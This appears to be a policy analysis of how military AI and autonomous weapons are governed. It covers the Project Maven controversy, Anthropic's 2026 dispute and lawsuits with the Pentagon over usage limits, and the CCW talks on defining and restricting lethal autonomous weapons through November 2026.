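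By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether states follow it. It can still help a smaller country that is about to buy autonomous weapons and has no policy of its own.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which at first attracted wider support:

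| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

By 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that spend most on their armed forces, would not sign these commitments, although voluntary commitments are supposed to be easier to agree on than a treaty. The documents had become more specific over time, which may explain some of the lost support, but the American refusal also reflected a new administration that was more suspicious of international rules on AI.

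### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and vehicles in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out, several thousand signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Peter Asaro helped write an open letter from academics supporting the employees.

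Google's management replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Employees answered that the military could use the same images to choose whom to kill. Maven later grew into the system that ranked targets in Iran, which supports the employees' argument. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, accused Google of a double standard because it ran an AI research centre in China, and the Chinese army might benefit from the centre's work. Supporters of Maven also thought better analysis could prevent mistaken attacks.

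In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. A few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for other technology mainly intended to injure people. It kept working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. Maven continued with other suppliers, and Palantir eventually became the most important of them.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They said the company would still follow international law and respect human rights. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

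Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. It kept the company out of some work and let employees object to specific contracts, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology elsewhere. Google could also withdraw the pledge without anyone else's approval, and did so when the technology had become far more useful to armies.

### Anthropic's refusal

By early 2026, the military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence analysis and planning. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He gave Anthropic until 27 February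 to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. Arkin gave a similar reason for supporting a moratorium in 2013. Amodei did not claim that autonomous weapons were wrong in themselves, so Anthropic could drop the limit if its models improved.

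The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. Officials said the military already has to obey the law and its own policies. Reports that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, added to the tension. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using its model, and officials worried that the company might object and restrict access.

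The two sides were arguing about a future use. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also notes that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which would have made the contract hard to interpret even if both sides had signed it.

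On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The military had up to six months to remove it. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered this use, because people approved the strikes.

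OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. OpenAI says the contract forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack, so this limit may rule out little that the Pentagon's own rules don't already prohibit.

### The lawsuits

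Anthropic filed lawsuits in California and Washington in March 2026 because the government had relied on two different laws. Later that month, a California judge temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

The final rulings also conflicted. In August the California judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep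 removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

The Washington judges asked whether the department had grounds to see a security risk, a question on which courts usually give the government a lot of latitude. They did not have to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The decision therefore shows suppliers how much they risk by insisting on limits, but it is not evidence that the limits were unreasonable.

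### Whether supplier terms can stand in for law

Limits set by companies have some advantages. Engineers who build a model often know its weaknesses better than the customer does, and a company can change its terms in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a law. A refusal can also start a public debate. Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the months after the dispute with Anthropic, and the Senate's defence bill included parts of them.

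A supplier can enforce its terms only if it knows how the customer uses the product, which is difficult on secret military networks. If it finds a violation, it can complain, sue or cut off access. Cutting off access during an operation could endanger soldiers and civilians, which is the Pentagon's best argument against giving a company that power. The argument is weaker when a company states its limits before signing, because the military can then buy from someone else.

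Company limits on military AI do little to restrict the military because it can turn to other suppliers. Google's departure did not end Maven, and Anthropic had at least three large competitors. The limits work only if every capable supplier holds to them, and each can win business by giving them up. NSPM-11 adds to this pressure by telling agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

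Company limits also raise a democratic objection, because nobody elected Amodei or Google's executives, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later use the same power for worse purposes. The Pentagon answers that the military will follow the law, but this carries limited weight while no American law specifically governs autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive. Congress could resolve this by setting the limits itself. All suppliers would then compete under the same rules, and none would lose a contract for insisting on them. The law would still bind only the United States, so Chinese and Russian companies would have no reason to follow it.

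## Negotiations at the United Nations

A treaty could set the same limits for American, Chinese and Russian forces if all three governments joined it. States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every member state, agreed on elements for a possible instrument, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. In November the CCW's review conference gave the group two years to draft the instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

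### How the CCW works

The CCW consists of a short general treaty and five protocols, which cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosives left behind after a war, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others. Rules on LAWS could become a sixth protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

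The 128 members decide by consensus, without voting. A chair asks whether anyone objects to a proposal, and it passes if nobody does. States that dislike it can still let it through, often after reading out a statement on how they interpret it, but a single formal objection blocks it. The same rule applies to procedure, so when Russia refused to accept the agenda for a GGE session in March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, delegates had to hold their discussions informally.

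States rarely need to go that far. Because decisions need everyone's agreement, other governments usually drop whatever the most reluctant one will not accept.

A protocol can affect even states that decline to join it, because it may put off buyers of their weapons or make their own use of those weapons look illegitimate. Consensus gives each state a veto, which it can use to prevent this. The veto is also a large part of the reason the military powers take part, and their participation matters because a rule they accepted would cover far more weapons than one they ignored.

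### From expert meetings to the two-tier approach

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they decided at the end of 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The chair drafts a report after each session and the states adopt it by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Any state can therefore keep language it opposes out of the reports.

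In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles:

1. IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
2. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. The way people and machines work together should ensure that armies use the weapons lawfully.
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
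5. States must determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon.
6. Developers should consider physical security, hacking and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons.
7. Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them to obey the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.
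10. The talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate forum, because it balances military necessity with humanitarian concerns.

The principles are not legally binding and prohibit nothing that existing law allows. The third principle does not specify how much human involvement is necessary. The eighth and tenth reassured governments that saw advantages in the technology.

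Many states wanted firmer rules and increasingly supported a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries proposed banning systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, as well as all those that target people. Governments that support the two-tier approach can therefore still disagree about which weapons to ban.

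At the review conference of December 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to negotiate one. The GGE's 2023 report partly followed the two-tier approach. It ruled out using weapons that cannot comply with IHL and listed ways to control the others, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The prohibition added little, because using such weapons was already illegal.

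Later that year the CCW's members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters of a treaty treat the work as preparation for negotiations, and let opponents say they had not agreed to negotiate one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text and kept revising it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

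### The definition of LAWS

On the last day, 4 September 2026, the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline, and the group adopted its report that evening. The report defines a LAWS as weapons and other components that together can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator intervening. The wording had changed several times. The Congressional Research Service quotes the November 2024 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the December 2025 version, and Sari (2026) quotes a later version by the Chair.

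| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and components | Identifies and/or selects a target, and engages it |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
| June 2026 | Weapons with "functionally integrated" components | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
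| September 2026, adopted | Weapons and components "operating together" | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target in a way that causes death |

The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" very late. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains what difference this could make. Under the old wording, a component was part of the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same but avoids terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and any of several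 weapons may attack it, and these roles can pass to other machines during the fight.

Suppose an army sends out 20 small drones, 15 with cameras and five with explosives. One camera drone spots a truck, a second confirms that it is military, and the nearest armed drone attacks it. Together the drones have identified, selected and engaged the truck, though no single drone did all three. The definition therefore covers the swarm, and an army cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several machines. The old wording would probably have covered this swarm too, since its drones depend on one another. The new wording may also cover a coastal radar that happened to supply the truck's position.

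The words "capable of" extend the definition further. Sari argues that, read literally, they could bring in parts of a network just because those parts might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to conduct a weapons review of equipment that is not a weapon, and he finds it unclear whether the GGE intended this. The number of combinations to review could also become unmanageable. If ten sensors can each pass targets to any of ten weapons, there are already 100 pairings. Reviewers could instead approve rules on which machines may join the network and what each may do.

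Shortly before the report was adopted, the Chair gave his own reading of the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, the Super aEgis II sentry gun would count as a LAWS because it can fire by itself, even though every customer has set it to wait for a human. A manufacturer also could not avoid the definition by describing a weapon that can kill people as a defence against drones.

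The system must also be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The 2024 version required it only to identify or select a target before engaging it, so this part of the definition became narrower. The Chair explained that a system counts as choosing its own target if people have specified only a class of targets, such as all tanks in an area, but not if they have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction, and the Harpy counts as autonomous under both.

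The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" is harder to interpret. States had argued for years about whether rules should cover only lethal weapons. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes delegates discussing a new definition from the Chair one Thursday in September 2025 and another suggestion, from the ICRC, the next day. The adopted phrase seems to exclude weapons that attack only equipment, but the Chair said that "capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon meant for use against equipment counts if it can kill someone. The Phalanx gun, which can fire on small boats with people on board, would probably count. The phrase may therefore exclude only weapons that are very unlikely to kill anyone.

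Finally, the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A person who only watches has not intervened, so weapons with a human on the loop seem to count. Maven and Lavender do not count as long as a person has to approve each strike.

The other elements apply to any weapon that falls under the definition, but that does not make the weapon illegal. The Chair called the definition a working one, so future negotiators can reopen it.

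### Prohibitions, human control, testing and responsibility

The prohibitions mainly apply existing law to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The July draft, which the Group of Governmental Experts revised during its last week, prohibited using a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought this rule essential. The rule applies to each use separately, so using the same drone could be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a busy district.

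The group's Chair deleted one paragraph after a disagreement over the word "shall". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected the word because it sounded like a treaty. He thought that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said that the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things.

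The provisions on the human role were the hardest to settle, and delegates negotiated them as a package in an informal evening session. The adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specifies measures for exercising them. The Chair said one measure essentially follows the 2023 report. Türkiye stated for the record that another does not rule out autonomous navigation or self-protection within a mission a person has authorised, which suggests that the measure restricts what a weapon may do beyond that mission.

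The drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September both the Chair and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgement" instead. If governments come to treat the change as important, some may argue that only the judgement has to be human, and that software can provide part of the control. Türkiye also said that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control by a person. Few supporters of human control ask for constant direct control, but they do want the words to require more than existing law does.

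The July draft required states to test LAWS in realistic and varied conditions, and to ensure that the weapons identified, selected and engaged targets in adequately predictable and reliable ways. It also required traceability and explainability, which would help investigators find out why a weapon attacked. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The Chair kept the provision but added explanations. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a system into a duty to ensure that they can understand it, because nobody can guarantee what another person understands. This change is reasonable, but it could help excuse an officer who never read the manual. The text sets no maximum error rate, so each army will decide what is reliable enough.

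The last group of elements covers responsibility and accountability, and builds on the principle that humans stay responsible. Late in the talks, the Chair cut one of the closing paragraphs to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. Armenia welcomed the references to a responsible human chain of command and to safeguards against bias, but regretted that the text omitted transfers of the weapons to other countries.

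Türkiye joined the consensus on the report without accepting what most other governments think they agreed to. Before joining, it declared that "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2.

Other governments were disappointed for the opposite reason. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not reflect all the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

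### Two limits that the text leaves out

The elements do not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants such a ban because it expects these weapons to attack civilians and surrendering soldiers by mistake, and to spread to police forces and armed groups.

The second missing limit would restrict LAWS to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC wants this limit, and the rolling text included it as late as December 2025, but the draft of July 2026 did not. IHL allows armies to attack an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A civilian bus, for example, can become a military objective through use when it carries soldiers to the front.

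The ICRC's reason is that the status of other objects can change while a weapon is searching. Suppose a commander learns that soldiers are using a certain kind of bus and launches a drone to find it. An hour later the soldiers have left and the bus is carrying families again. The drone may identify the bus correctly and still kill civilians. This is much less likely with a tank, because tanks have no ordinary civilian use.

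States that oppose new rules have generally argued that existing law is enough, an argument that would count against both limits. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that LAWS could reduce harm to civilians in war. On this view, if a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter or destroy a bus full of troops, an army should be free to use a machine that is at least as accurate to do the same.

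The limit on objects would also have military drawbacks. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine often travel in ordinary vans or on motorcycles, and a drone restricted to tanks and other purely military equipment could not attack them unless a person chose the target. Commanders could not use such drones against these vehicles where jamming makes remote control impossible.

Existing law requires someone to judge whether a particular object, such as a bus, is a military objective at the time of attack, and critics doubt a machine can make that judgement. Limiting targets to a fixed list of military equipment would remove most of the difficulty, and inspectors could check the list more easily than a machine's judgement. The case for this limit is therefore strong wherever civilians are nearby, and it does not depend on the disputed arguments about dignity. The case is weaker on battlefields that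 civilians have left, and states might accept the limit more readily if it exempted those battlefields.

### The General Assembly and the case for leaving the CCW

States can also take up LAWS at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution and no state has a veto. Austria has led a series of resolutions there since 2023. In the First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 did so on 29 October 2026.

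Support for the resolutions has been very broad from the beginning but has not grown. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, and Russia opposed all three. None of the resolutions called for a treaty, so a state could vote for all of them without committing itself to binding rules. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. The third called on the CCW's members to complete the set of elements with a view to future negotiations.

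The Assembly could go further and start treaty negotiations by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. The more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW could take part in Assembly negotiations. Those negotiations could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, whereas the CCW covers only armed conflict.

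The main argument against moving the talks out of the CCW is that the states with the most advanced weapons might not follow. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Russia called it counterproductive to discuss LAWS anywhere but the CCW. Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to the subject because it brings together legal, military and technical expertise, and China also wants the talks to continue there by consensus. In September, supporters of the CCW could point out that it had just produced an agreed text that included a definition, something the General Assembly had not attempted.

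The choice between a treaty among willing states and the CCW process depends partly on the aim. Neither a treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join nor a CCW process in which they block binding rules will directly restrain those two countries. If the aim is to stop the weapons spreading, a treaty among willing states could help by restricting their purchases and exports, though it would not cover important producers such as Türkiye.

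States can negotiate in more than one forum. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. The General Assembly has begun such discussions, and they could cover systems like Maven that the CCW's definition leaves out. However, governments opposed to binding rules could cite the talks in each forum as a reason to delay in the other.

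### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue. On 25 August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly appealed to states to negotiate a binding instrument. In 2023 they had asked for a treaty by 2026.

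By early September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken on behalf of only 42 such states. But states had expressed this support for versions of the text from before the final week's changes.

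A majority was still far from consensus. Automated Decision Research also looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March session, a list topped by Russia. Thirteen supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

Two proposals before the conference would have led to a draft protocol:

| Proposal | Timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
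| Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |

Schialer, who chaired the conference's committee on LAWS, published his proposed compromise on 23 October. It gave negotiators a year longer than the seven countries wanted but kept the word "protocol", which implied a binding result. The seven, three of them European Union members, argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

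Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. According to Jurist, a legal news site, the United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Russia also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule prevented them from overruling Russia and the United States.

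The conference ran over schedule and reached agreement on Saturday, 21 November. The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. It will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the CCW's members will decide. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

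Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward and pointed out that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted. The GGE previously had to collect elements of an instrument and must now write one, which will force governments to settle at least some of the questions they avoided in September. But Russia and the United States have conceded nothing, since either can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

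The delay may help either side. Two more years of war and rapid progress in AI could persuade hesitant governments that they need rules. But armies will also buy more autonomous weapons in that time, and may become less willing to accept limits as they rely on them more. A non-binding framework could still influence military manuals and national laws, as the American directive has influenced other countries' policies, but a government could abandon it without breaking any treaty.

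Negotiators can also return to the limits missing from the September text. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
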